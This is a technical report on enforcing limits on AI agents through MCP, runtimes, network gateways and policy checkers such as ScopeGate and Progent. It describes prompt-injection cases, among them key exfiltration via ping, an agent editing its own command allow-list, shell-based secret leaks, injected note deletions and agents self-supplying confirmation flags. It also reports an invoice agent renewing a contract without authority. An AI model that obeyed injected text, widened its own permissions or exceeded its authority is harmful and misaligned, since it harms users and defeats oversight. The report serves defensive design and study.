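# Where to enforce limits on AI agents: protocol, runtime or network

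## Agents, their powers and the enforcement point

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that executes the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, process invoices and run cloud services, and most of this work changes something outside the model, such as a file, a customer record or a bank balance. An agent that can make useful changes can also make harmful ones, by mistake or because someone has given it deceptive input. Its operator can place limits in the protocol that carries the agent's requests, in the runtime that executes them, or in the network they cross, and a limit that works in one of these places may be useless in another. Most of the ideas for comparing these places date from the 1970s and 1980s, when computer scientists had to protect users of large shared computers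 from each other.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) therefore proposes controlling payments, file changes and calls to other services in the ordinary software around the model, where they happen. Engineers call the software immediately around the model the harness. It builds the prompt, gives the model a list of available tools, and checks the output for a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. When it finds one, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops the loop. A single sentence from a user can set off many turns. In an example from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a user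 asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary, and the agent searches the email, retrieves messages and writes to disk.

An online shop might use an agent to answer customers. The agent reads their email, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It also has a shell, a text interface that lets it run commands on a computer.

The agent reaches the email, order and refund functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools that separate servers offer. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes these tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. The shell comes with the harness and needs no server. One kind of tool call, "run this command", covers everything that the agent's account on that computer is allowed to do, from listing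 a folder to sending a web request. The agent can also load a skill, a folder of written instructions that it then follows. The instructions only steer the model towards tool calls and shell commands, which run in the usual way.

Emails, web pages, tool results and skills enter the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text the model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. In one of the eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examine, a malicious prompt hidden in a code file led the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys from a settings file. The agent then ran `ping`, a command for testing network connections, with the secrets in the address, and the computer's attempt to look up that address sent them to the attacker. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but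 its developers had mistakenly let `ping` run without approval.

Training models to ignore instructions in what they read would remove many of these attacks, but an agent sometimes needs to follow such instructions to be useful. If a user asks for a summary of a bug report and the report depends on another one, a good agent reads both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and neither is easy for a model to judge. They add that a model that obeyed no instructions in its data would still have to use the data. A poisoned example in a tool's description can bias the arguments of a later call without containing an instruction.

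### Policies and the reference monitor

A policy is a rule stating which actions an agent may take, on what, and under which conditions. An enforcement point is the component that receives an action before it happens and can stop it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described this as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a guarded door.

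Three years earlier Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had set out what such a guard must be like. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel behind the study assumed that some legitimate user would be malicious. Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what that user's programs may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

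1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, failed to provide an adequate monitor. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read and write files, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to examine completely.

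The same requirements rule out the model as the guard. Nobody can analyse a large language model completely, and the text it reads can alter its behaviour, which is a form of tampering. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a monitor correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the other 1%. Conventional code around the model can fail too. In another of their cases, prompt injection led the coding agent Amp to edit its own configuration file, adding commands to the list of those it could run without asking. The check on commands still ran, but it used the altered list.

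Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, and they were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, since the authority behind it may have changed. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block legitimate work, so someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access lets something through unnoticed, possibly for years.

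Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It limits the damage from both errors and attacks. The principle is hard to apply to agents because the job changes with every request. The developer of a phone app knows in advance what the app is for and can ask for matching permissions. When a user tells a browser agent to comment on one issue in a software project, the agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box, not to use anything else in the project or the user's browser session. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change again, and by then the agent has read text that strangers wrote. Christodorescu and colleagues treat how to derive such policies securely from plain-language tasks as an open research problem. They note that an agent typically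 has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them.

### Confused deputies and ambient authority

An access check that runs every time can still allow the wrong action if it checks the wrong party's authority. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept statistics on its own use. To let it update the statistics file, the staff gave it a licence to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file a user named, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let it overwrite the billing information.

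The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. A confused deputy is a program induced in this way to use its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but rejected the idea because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. Tymshare tried a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each request, but then found applications that needed more than two.

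The compiler's licence was a case of ambient authority, which a program has merely because of the session or account it runs in. The licence applied to every file the compiler opened, whatever the purpose. Agents commonly work this way. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes an employee, Joe, one of whose background agents has a slightly too broad prompt and makes unwanted changes in a ticketing system. The system records the agent's changes and Joe's own under the same name, so nobody can tell them apart when undoing the damage. The shop's agent is exposed to a worse form of Hardy's problem. It has the shop's authority to pay refunds, and it acts on emails that any stranger can send. It can mistake text in those emails for orders from its owner, whereas Tymshare's compiler never mistook a file name for an order.

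Hardy's own remedy was the "capability", a word with three meanings. In computer security, it has long meant what Saltzer and Schroeder call an unforgeable ticket, which names an object and proves that the holder may use it. This report calls such a ticket a "capability token" and uses "capability" in the ordinary AI sense of something an agent can do, such as issuing refunds. MCP clients and servers also list the protocol features they support as "capabilities", but such a list grants no authority over a customer's money.

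### The path of one tool call

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model reads the email, looks up the order, and outputs a request to run the refund tool with an order number, an amount and a destination account. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) names the programs that then handle the request. The host, the application that contains the agent, passes the request to a client, a connector that serves exactly one server. The client sends it to the refund server. The server contacts the payment system and sends a reply back along the same path, and the harness adds the reply to the model's text.

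The protocol is the agreed format of the messages between client and server, including what each side declares about itself. The runtime is the harness or host together with the environment in which it executes, such as a container or a laptop account. It has the request before any message is sent, and it starts every shell command. The network carries traffic from the runtime to the refund server and from there to the payment system, and an operator can put a checkpoint on either connection. Some calls don't use the network, because an MCP server can be a local process that reads a local file. Shell commands don't use the protocol, because the harness starts a process that can open any connections the runtime and network allow.

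The same act also looks different at each enforcement point. The runtime can read the refund's amount and account as named arguments, while a checkpoint on the network may see only that one machine has contacted another. But checking closer to the model does not always reveal more. An agent that operates a web browser outputs clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks makes little sense. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which instead checks the web requests the clicks produce, where a purchase or a deletion is recognisable.

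Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* puts enforcement in "the harness and the network, not the prompt", and Brooker argues for a deterministic "box" outside the agent. In Brooker's cloud version, the runtime blocks all outgoing packets except those to a gateway, a shared proxy that applies policy to each tool call. The design depends on both the runtime and the gateway, because the agent could bypass the gateway's rules if it had another way out. Brooker concedes in a footnote that the tools behind the gateway must also resist becoming confused deputies, tricked into misusing their own authority.

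"Capability border" has no settled definition. Here it means a boundary outside the model that fixes what the agent can reach, whatever the agent is told. Brooker's box is close to this sense. The nearest wording elsewhere is "capability invocation boundary", from *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, a proposed framework for signed agent policies. But that term refers to each point where an agent invokes a capability and the framework issues a receipt for its decision.

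### Five test cases

A border around the shop's agent should leave it able to refund a broken kettle. Five situations make that difficult.

1. The unverified refund. An email about a genuine order asks for the money to go to a new bank account that nobody has checked. The tool and the amount are both acceptable, and only one argument is wrong. Brooker prints a sample policy for a refund agent that permits the call if the caller has the right username and the amount is below 500. A rule with only those conditions would pass this refund.

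2. The leak to an approved domain. The shop lets its agent upload files to a large file-sharing service because suppliers collect reports there. Injected text leads the agent to upload customers' addresses to the same service, into a stranger's account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends reviewing an agent's powers in combination for this reason, since access to sensitive data together with any means of sending it out creates a path for disclosure.

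3. The shell detour. The shop puts careful checks on the refund tool, but the payment system also accepts ordinary web requests, and a working key lies in the agent's environment. A shell command can then reach the same payment function without touching the tool. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls, and attackers have already used the shell of the coding agent Devin to send secrets from its environment to their own server.

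4. The over-privileged subtask. The agent starts a second agent to sort a week of complaints by topic. Sorting requires permission to read those emails. The second agent receives the first one's whole session, with refunds and the shell included, and one of the complaints contains an injected instruction.

5. The harmful skill. A skill for clearing old complaints directs the agent to find every order with an open complaint, refund it in full and close the case. The accounts are verified, each amount is under the limit, and the agent may use every tool involved, yet the shop pays out on complaints that nobody has examined. OpenAI describes a related failure that needs neither a skill nor an attacker. An invoice agent discovers that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. Policy may permit both the vendor and the amount, but nobody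 gave the agent authority to sign a contract.

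## What the Model Context Protocol can state and what it can enforce

The Model Context Protocol has two kinds of control over tools, authorisation and annotations. Authorisation determines whether a client may use a server, and the server enforces it by refusing unauthorised requests. Annotations describe what each tool does, but the protocol cannot check that they are true. The specification of 28 July 2026 tightened the authorisation rules and put each tool's name where a gateway can easily read it.

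### Access to a server

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers that use it follow OAuth, the standard that lets one service use a person's account on another without learning the password. Suppose the shop's refund server requires authorisation. The client's first request has no credentials, so the server responds with status 401 and usually a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "read refunds" or "issue refunds". The client opens a browser, where a staff member logs in and approves access. An authorisation server then issues an access token, a string that the client must attach to every request.

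Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) ties each token to one server. The client must name that server when it requests the token, and a server must not accept or forward tokens meant for another server. If an agent sends the refund server a token for the order server, the refund server must therefore reject it.

Scopes are a coarse form of least privilege. A server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so a client with read access might never see the refund tool. If a client attempts something its scopes don't allow, the server should answer with status 403 and name the missing scopes. The client can then request a new token with more scopes, which is called step-up authorisation. It requests its old scopes along with the new ones to keep permissions it needs elsewhere, so its authority tends to grow. An agent that steps up to issue one refund can still issue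 refunds until the token expires, even after it goes back to reading complaints.

The shop could give its complaint-sorting agent a separate token with permission only to read email. That would solve the over-privileged subtask problem for MCP tools. The specification recommends requesting only necessary scopes, but a server cannot determine which scopes a subtask needs. The server can require different scopes depending on a call's arguments, such as an extra one for large refunds. That rule would be part of the server's own code, and the protocol would supply only the means of refusing the call.

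Normally, each employee approves each server separately. The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which staff log in. According to the Model Context Protocol project, an administrator sets which groups and roles may use which servers. When an employee logs in, the client obtains a signed statement from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token from the server's authorisation server, without showing the employee a consent screen. Atlassian, which offers the extension in a private beta, still issues its own scoped tokens after checking the statement. The exchange works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorisation server all support it.

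The extension gives a company one place to grant or withdraw access to a server, and one record of those decisions. But access depends on the employee's groups and roles. In Cloudflare's ticketing example, the extension could establish that Joe may connect an agent to the system, but the agent could still change any ticket Joe's token covers.

The July specification also made six smaller changes to authorisation. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says they apply established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. One requires a client to check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response names the server. This check matters more for agents than for most software, because one agent may connect to dozens of servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to make the client mistake that server for another.

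### Tool annotations

A client that has gained access can request the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a format for its arguments, and it may also have annotations. Four of these describe behaviour:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if absent | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
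| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Treat its output as untrusted |

A client should assume that a tool without annotations may destroy data and contact outsiders. These assumptions are fail-safe defaults in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense if clients act on them.

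The word "hint" reflects a disagreement among developers when they first discussed annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

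In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers defended this compromise while considering five proposals for new annotations. They distinguished hints, which can usefully inform a decision even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are useful only if they hold. The protocol will not stop a tool marked as read-only from deleting files. So if a proposed annotation is useful only when true, the maintainers want it moved to the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox.

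Annotations are more useful when the same organisation runs both the client and the server. The shop wrote its own refund server, so it can rely on that server's annotations and require approval for every tool marked destructive. It has no such assurance about a server downloaded from the internet. According to the maintainers, however, most clients trust all installed servers equally.

Clients also made little use of annotations. The maintainers knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled. That figure covers one product's setting and is little evidence of how accurate annotations are, but it suggests that most users don't turn on an optional restriction. According to the maintainers, developers building autonomous agents found confirmations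 a nuisance and relied on sandboxes, while enterprise users wanted more annotations than the protocol had.

### One tool call under the July 2026 specification

Until July 2026, a client calling a tool over HTTP first had to exchange opening messages with the server. The server could then assign a session number, which the client repeated in every later request. The new specification removed both the opening exchange and the session, so each request now has to carry everything the server needs. A refund for the broken kettle might look like this, leaving out some required metadata:

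```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order": "K-1042",
      "amount_cents": 3500,
      "account": "ACCOUNT_NUMBER"
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the gap are HTTP headers, and the text below it is the body. The client copies the method and the tool's name from the body into `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires both headers for a tool call, and any server that processes the body must check that they match it. If they differ or a header is missing, the server must reject the request with status 400 and error code −32020, `HeaderMismatch`. Without this rule, a gateway could approve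 a harmless order lookup named in the header while the server issued the refund named in the body.

The Model Context Protocol release candidate of May 2026 included the required headers and the rejection rule, and the final version kept them. Earlier drafts used the error code −32001, and Körbächer (2026) warns in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that some documentation still gives it.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, gateways can now "route and authorize on headers directly". Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, more cautiously call the headers routing hints supplied by the client, suitable for a coarse filter at the gateway, and want the real authorisation done inside the tool, on the actual arguments. Their caution is justified because the gateway acts on the header before the server has compared it with the body, so the filter's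 reliability depends on that later comparison. Older versions of the protocol don't require the comparison, so the specification recommends that gateways enforcing policy on these headers reject requests that declare an old version or none.

With that precaution, a gateway can control who may call which tool on which server, and how often, without reading the body. The shop could block `issue_refund` for the agent that sorts complaints. It could also cap refunds at twenty an hour. The harmful skill could still refund unexamined complaints, but the cap would limit the loss before somebody noticed. The unverified refund would pass, because the account number is in the body, which the gateway doesn't read.

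The one exception for argument values is that a server's author can mark an argument with `x-mcp-header`, and the client must then copy its value into a header too. The specification's example is the region in which a database query runs. Körbächer describes a rule that limits each customer organisation to ten database queries a minute and bars test machines from querying one European region. Before July, a gateway had to parse every request body to enforce such a rule. Now it can match headers, though it has to decode some of them first. For example, the region name São Paulo is sent encoded because of its accent, so a rule that checks the undecoded header for the plain name will miss it.

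This exception only partly helps with the refund. The amount can travel in a header if the server expresses it as a whole number of cents, since the specification excludes the number type that allows decimals. The account number is less suitable because every intermediary that handles the request can read its headers, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises against marking personal information for copying. Even if the gateway received the account number, it could not confirm that anyone had verified it without a check against the shop's own records.

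Removing the session also changes how a server keeps track of work in progress. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket now gives the model a handle, such as a basket number, to include in later calls. For servers that use authorisation, the specification calls the handle "a name, not a capability", meaning that holding it does not grant access and the server should check the caller's authority over the basket on every call. Körbächer points out that the handle passes through the text the model reads, where an injected instruction could cause it to be reused.

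Nwodo and Garg consider the end of sessions the most consequential change for authorisation, because some systems checked the caller once and then relied on the session. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered approval. But, as Körbächer notes, clients using authorisation over HTTP already had to send their token with every request, so servers that checked it each time have less to change.

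### The case for control in the protocol

The argument for putting limits in the protocol assumes that all of an agent's tool calls use MCP, that clients and servers both implement its controls, and that the servers' declarations about their tools are true. If so, an operator can govern every action with one set of rules, whatever agent or server is involved.

The first premise is false for the shop, because its agent's shell commands bypass MCP. The maintainers acknowledged in March that a single injected instruction could make an agent with an unrestrained shell leak data, whether MCP or the host provided the shell. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits, but downloads don't show what share of agents' actions use the protocol.

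Even calls that use MCP may escape some of its controls. The authorisation rules and the new headers apply to HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts. If the shell runs with the same settings, the agent can read those credentials there and again bypass MCP. An operator can ensure that every call goes through MCP by building an agent with no shell and no tools outside MCP. This is practical for some customer-service work, but hardly for a coding agent.

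The second premise has been easier to test, since the specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and both sides can provide for this. The host can ask the user before sending the call. The server can also ask, through a feature called elicitation, in which it answers the call with a question, the host shows it to the user, and the client repeats the call with the answer. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of both sides to see how often a person would get to decide. From a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry, they estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server side (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). They also examined 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits. In their default settings, 32 had no approval step, and on 39 of the 41 a destructive hint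 changed nothing.

Servers and hosts often each leave it to the other to confirm destructive actions with the user. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server, which can delete an entire database, asks the user first if the host can relay the question and otherwise goes ahead. By default the coding agent Cline neither relays such questions nor prompts before MCP calls, so its user would not be asked before the database was deleted. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask through elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the question, 130 of them can still run without a person's answer, and 100 of those accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself.

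They also tested an attack in which a user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one of them, and the list contained an injected instruction to delete another note, "tax records 2025". Four of five low-cost models deleted that second note, in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never tried. When only an annotation protected the note, all 180 attempts succeeded. When the server required a confirmation flag that the injected text didn't mention, the models supplied it themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts. Stronger models might attempt such deletions less often.

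These results describe default settings, which developers can change. Twelve of the 16 development kits offer an approval option or a place to add one. Closed-source products also seem to do better. Of all pairings of a sampled destructive tool with one of the 25 open-source applications, 60.7% had no enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, judged from their documentation, lowered this to 47.5%.

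As for the third premise, many servers declare nothing. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools, and every server in the sample annotated either all of its tools or none. A missing annotation is safe if the client assumes the worst, but the client then has to treat an order lookup as cautiously as a refund. False declarations are more dangerous, and Yao and colleagues found destructive tools marked as read-only or non-destructive. False declarations can arise without an attacker. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a tool's description and its code can diverge simply because the documentation falls out of date.

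A true declaration may still be too coarse. `openWorldHint` is correctly set to true for the shop's file-upload tool, whether the tool is uploading a supplier's report or sending customers' addresses to a stranger. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers and found the annotations in wide use but limited to general hints about single calls. They studied tasks that go wrong even though each tool works. Suppose the refund server pays a customer but its acknowledgement gets lost. If the agent tries again, the shop may pay twice, but if the agent assumes success whenever an acknowledgement is missing, a customer whose payment failed gets nothing. To avoid both errors, the agent's runtime needs a way to look up the outcome, or an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request. `idempotentHint` covers part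 of this by marking calls that are safe to repeat. Trofimov and Novikov list eight such failures and conclude that the standard annotations cannot fully express what is needed to rule out any of them.

Microsoft made a broader criticism of MCP in April 2026, when it introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks tool calls against policy. It argued that MCP has no built-in point for deciding whether a particular agent may call a particular tool with particular arguments at that time. A server can decide this for its own tools, as the refund server could for large amounts. But it has no record of what the agent has read or which other tools the agent can use, so rules that depend on those facts have to run elsewhere.

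Supporters of protocol-level control can argue that the protocol's shared vocabulary makes policies enforced elsewhere portable. Every annotated tool uses the same four fields, and every HTTP tool call under the new specification puts the tool's name in the same header. An operator can therefore write a rule such as "ask before any destructive call" once and apply it to servers from different developers. The coding agent Codex CLI already works roughly this way. It prompts the user unless the annotations mark a tool as non-destructive and either read-only or confined to a closed domain.

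Yao and colleagues estimated what would happen if every host prompted for any tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive. The share of application–tool combinations without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining combinations would involve destructive tools that are marked as read-only or non-destructive and have no confirmation step of their own. Making every host relay servers' confirmation requests would reduce the share only to 56.7%, because so few servers send them. The 5.4% estimate is somewhat optimistic, since it rose to at least 10.6% across all hosts when the researchers included destructive tools that their automated search had missed. The rule would also interrupt people far more often. For tools that the search had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of combinations that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Still, this is good evidence for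 the portability argument, since the large improvement comes from hosts acting on fields that the protocol already has.

Tool names are less portable than annotations. They only have to be unique within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and a rule about `issue_refund` will not cover another server's `send_money_back`. The protocol also gives a host no way to declare that it obtains human approval. If every destructive tool refused to run until its own server got an answer from a person, 71% of the application–tool combinations would end in refusal. In some of these, the user would already have approved the call in the host, but the server could not see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest adding such a declaration to the protocol. Servers would then have to decide which hosts to believe, just as hosts already have to decide which servers' annotations to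 believe.

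## Offering a tool and authorising a call

An operator can restrict an agent's tools at two moments. Before the agent starts, the operator chooses which tools to include in the list given to the model. When the model requests a call, the operator's software can check the call and its arguments before running it, which is known as per-call authorisation. For example, the operator decides whether to give the shop's agent a refund tool, and the software can then check whether the agent may pay a particular amount to a particular account.

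Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues for limiting which tools an agent is offered, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly it reasons. The agent that sorts complaints never needs to pay anyone, so the shop should leave the refund tool off its list. But the agent that answers customers needs that tool, and the list offers no protection against its misuse. Most software also compares a call's arguments with the tool's schema, the declared format of its inputs. This check rejects a refund whose amount is a word, but it accepts a refund to a stranger's account because the account number has the right format.

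*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege further, into which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the call may use, what data the model gets back, and what authority a sub-agent receives.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that supplies the loop between model and tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It found that, as of June 2026, none of the three had a default deterministic check that compares the argument values with a policy after the model requests a call, and refuses the call if they violate it.

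LangChain finds the requested tool by name, usually checks the shape of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that run at each step, but these observe the call and aren't guaranteed to be able to stop it. LangChain also offers middleware for getting a person's approval of calls, but the developer has to install it. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit has two useful limits, a list of permitted actions and a payment key with restricted scope. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied.

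To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain real tools connected to an imitation payment system, then fed it a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change. Because the output was fixed, the test shows how the framework handles such a call but not how often models produce one. A companion benchmark tested this in 27 models, using injected instructions that presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheap models, of the sort a company might use for high-volume traffic, attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

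The audit covers default settings in particular versions of the code, and later releases may differ. It doesn't cover Stripe's own hosted server, which may add checks. It reports no vulnerability in the usual sense, because the frameworks leave authorisation to the developer. That division of work is defensible, but a developer who has chosen the tools carefully and restricted the payment key could reasonably think nothing more was needed.

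### ScopeGate and the unverified refund

Mellafe Zuvic also built a remedy, ScopeGate, a program between the model and the tools that allows or refuses each call by fixed rules. No model takes part in the decision. The main worked example is the payout-account change, but the same checks fit the shop's refund. Suppose the shop's policy contains the refund tool, a set of verified accounts and a ceiling of 50,000 cents, and an email persuades the agent to send 3,500 cents for a kettle to a new account. ScopeGate applies its checks in this order:

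1. Scope. The policy must list the tool. It lists `issue_refund`, so the call continues. ScopeGate would refuse an unlisted or misspelled name.
2. Authorisation. Every restricted argument must have a permitted value. The new account is not in the verified set, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the refund tool never runs.
3. Money ceiling. If the account had been verified, the amount would have to be a finite number from zero to the ceiling.
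4. Idempotency. The call would then need a key identifying the payment, supplied by trusted code, to limit the damage from repeated requests.
5. Default deny. ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check, and it treats an error during checking as a refusal.

A set of verified accounts is too coarse a check for a shop with thousands of customers. ScopeGate checks each argument separately, so an attacker who was also a verified customer could receive the refund for somebody else's order. Preventing that requires a rule that ties the account to the order. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation so that nobody can tamper with it. If staff verify a customer's new account during a conversation, the agent cannot use that account until the next conversation.

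Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared attacks, including look-alike characters, altered tool names, wrong data types and odd amounts. None got through. The tests had already exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because it checked only whether the amount was above the ceiling. In a second test, a model acting as the attacker read ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised attempts. Of the other 11, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls, which it allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls it was tested on.

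The attack results are what one would expect from comparing a value with a short list, and they mainly show that the code does this correctly. The attacks came from one author and one model with a small budget. The test of ten legitimate calls is too small to show how often the gate would block such calls: a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of them would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten. ScopeGate protects only calls that pass through it, and the shop's shell provides a way around it. Mellafe Zuvic notes that the check could run in the application, a sidecar or a gateway, provided that every call with side effects goes through it.

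### Progent's policy language

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a more expressive check at the same point. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids calls, sets conditions on the arguments, and gives a fallback for blocked calls. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, measure a list's length or match a text pattern, and a rule can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The software stores rules in JSON Schema, a common format for describing data. In a slightly shortened form of the paper's notation, two rules for the shop might be:

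```text
allow issue_refund when {
  order == "K-1042" and
  amount_cents <= 3500 and
  account == "ACCOUNT_ON_FILE"
}

forbid issue_refund when {
  50000 < amount_cents
}, fallback request user inspection
```

The first rule ties the account to the order, which ScopeGate's separate lists cannot do. When the agent requests a refund to a new account, Progent collects the rules for `issue_refund` and checks them against the call's actual values, starting with the rules that forbid calls. The second rule doesn't apply because the amount is 3,500 cents. The first rule fails because the new account isn't the one tied to the order. No other rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it.

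A fallback can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the agent in place of the tool's result. Shi and colleagues normally use the message, which explains the refusal and tells the agent to continue the user's task with other tools or arguments. An agent that made an honest mistake can then correct it and carry on. A manipulated agent can also try again, but the same rules apply to each new call.

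A policy as specific as the first rule is useful for only one refund, and nobody will write one by hand for every request, so in Progent a model writes it. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the policy only allows the agent to search for an email with the right sender and subject. The email requests that a summary of recent messages be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the Slack account and post there. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

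The policy-writing model is at risk because it reads the same injected text as the agent. Progent reduces this exposure by splitting each update into two steps. First, a model decides whether a tool call is likely to require a policy change, without reading the call's result. A model reads the result and proposes new rules only if the first step finds that a change is likely.

An SMT solver, a conventional program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then compares the proposal with the current policy. It checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. If A(P) is the set of calls allowed by policy P, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Progent applies narrowings immediately. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. Between approvals, the agent's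 permissions can therefore shrink but never grow, whatever input either model has received. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. In their tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, which has ten kinds of agent, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

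These figures come from runs that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver never stopped a new permission from taking effect, so the runs did not test monotonic confinement. They show that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, usually wrote sensible policies even after reading injected text, and that Progent then enforced them. When the first policy stayed unchanged, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Refusing all expansions was slightly more secure than approving them all, and with a careful human reviewer, no attacks succeeded.

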